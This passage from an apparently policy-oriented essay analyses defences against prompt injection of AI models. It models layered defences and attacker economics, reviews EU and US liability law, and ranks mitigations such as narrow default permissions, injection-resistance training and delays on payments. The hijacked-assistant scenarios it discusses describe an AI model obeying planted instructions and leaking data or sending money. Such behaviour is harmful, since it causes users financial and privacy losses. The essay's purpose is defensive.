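If each layer fails 10 percent of the time, one extra layer offsets a tenfold increase in attacks, and six offset a millionfold increase. Weaker layers also help, but if each fails 43 percent of the time, defenders need about 16 extra layers to offset the same millionfold increase.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn from failure, so a layer stays broken once they have beaten it. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of detection. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 layers is just under 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed or the detection rate lowers that chance to roughly one in 100 million.

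These results depend on the layers failing independently. A filter built on a language model may miss the same message that fools the agent, especially if both use the same model. Lohn considers many creative attackers, whereas a mass mailing repeats one attack. He notes that copies of a worm usually all succeed or all fail against a given target.

Suppose the average gain in the middle case is $100 instead of $10, and each new layer lets a fifth of takeovers through. With one layer, the attacker makes 640 takeovers and earns a profit of $43,000. With three independent layers, the attacker makes about 26 takeovers and loses about $18,400. If all three layers have the same weakness, the profit could stay at $43,000. A vendor should therefore combine defences that work in different ways, such as a well-trained model, narrow permissions and a delay on payments.

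Many of these layers are expensive to add. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 33 needed extra computing, 10 needed a person to step in, and 7 required large changes to the agent's structure.

### Users bear losses that vendors could prevent

The vendor of an assistant chooses its default permissions, but the user loses money or private data when a thief exploits those permissions. People who wrote to the user may be harmed too, although they never chose the assistant. Economists call these harms externalities, because the vendor's choice imposes them on others. But the vendor loses customers if cautious defaults make the assistant complete fewer tasks, because customers can judge convenience much more easily than security.

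The victims can also lose much more than the attacker gains. If each of the 3,200 victims in the middle case spent two hours changing passwords, and their time was worth $15 an hour, they would lose $96,000, three times the attacker's income. A defence that makes the campaign barely unprofitable may therefore be worth improving further.

Vendors could instead tell users to be careful. In 2009, Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are often rational, because the time it takes to follow is worth more than the expected loss. He valued one hour of every online American adult's time at about $2.6 billion, far more than his estimate of a year's direct losses to phishing.

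The same reasoning applies to approving an assistant's actions. Reviewing ten requests a day, at ten seconds each, takes about ten hours a year, worth about $150 at the same wage. If one user in a hundred would otherwise lose $1,000 a year, the average loss is $10 per user. Such advice makes sense for someone with unusually valuable data, but for most people it costs more than it saves.

Lawmakers could make model providers pay for the losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out that a liable provider might easily pass the cost on to the companies that build on its model, through higher fees. Users would ultimately pay, much as they would for insurance. Liability would still help if a provider could undercut its rivals by preventing losses for less than it would pay in compensation.

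European law only partly does this. The 2024 Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since September 11, 2026, and to give a first warning within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, they must also ship products with secure default settings and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The act could therefore require settings like OpenClaw's sandbox to be on by default. However, it largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and it may not cover a purely online assistant.

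The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files, but not for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own. Copying a mailbox does not destroy or corrupt its data, so many victims of a hijacked assistant would have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules.

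American work is at an earlier stage and is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents in January 2026 and started an initiative on standards for them in February. Standards could help courts, insurers and corporate buyers judge whether a vendor took reasonable care, though they do not compensate anyone.

### Priorities

1. Vendors should ship assistants that cannot read strangers' text, reach private data and send things out in the same task unless the user chooses this. Better wording does not get an attacker around a missing permission, and most people keep the default settings. For self-hosted agents, the sandbox should be on by default. The main dispute is over how much useful work people would lose.
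2. Developers should keep training models to resist injections and test them against attackers who adapt. Training costs users little and has greatly reduced takeover rates in the best models. Li and colleagues see it as the most practical defence, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider anything that relies on the model's judgement too fragile. It ranks second here because a new message can undo the gains.
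3. Vendors and banks should limit or delay payments to strangers, and vendors should do the same for private data going to new addresses. These limits work even when the model has been fooled, and they rarely interrupt ordinary work.
4. Vendors should look for the same odd behaviour across many accounts and practise blocking a message within minutes. This could ruin a mass campaign, but some users will already have lost data, and small attacks may go unnoticed.
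5. Companies should use designs like CaMeL for agents with predictable tasks and access to valuable data. They offer the strongest protection, but too many tasks still fail for general use. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the cost to fall as models improve, whereas the AgentDyn results suggest that open-ended work needs a different design.
6. Asking users to be vigilant comes last. It takes time from everyone to protect a few, and people who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve.
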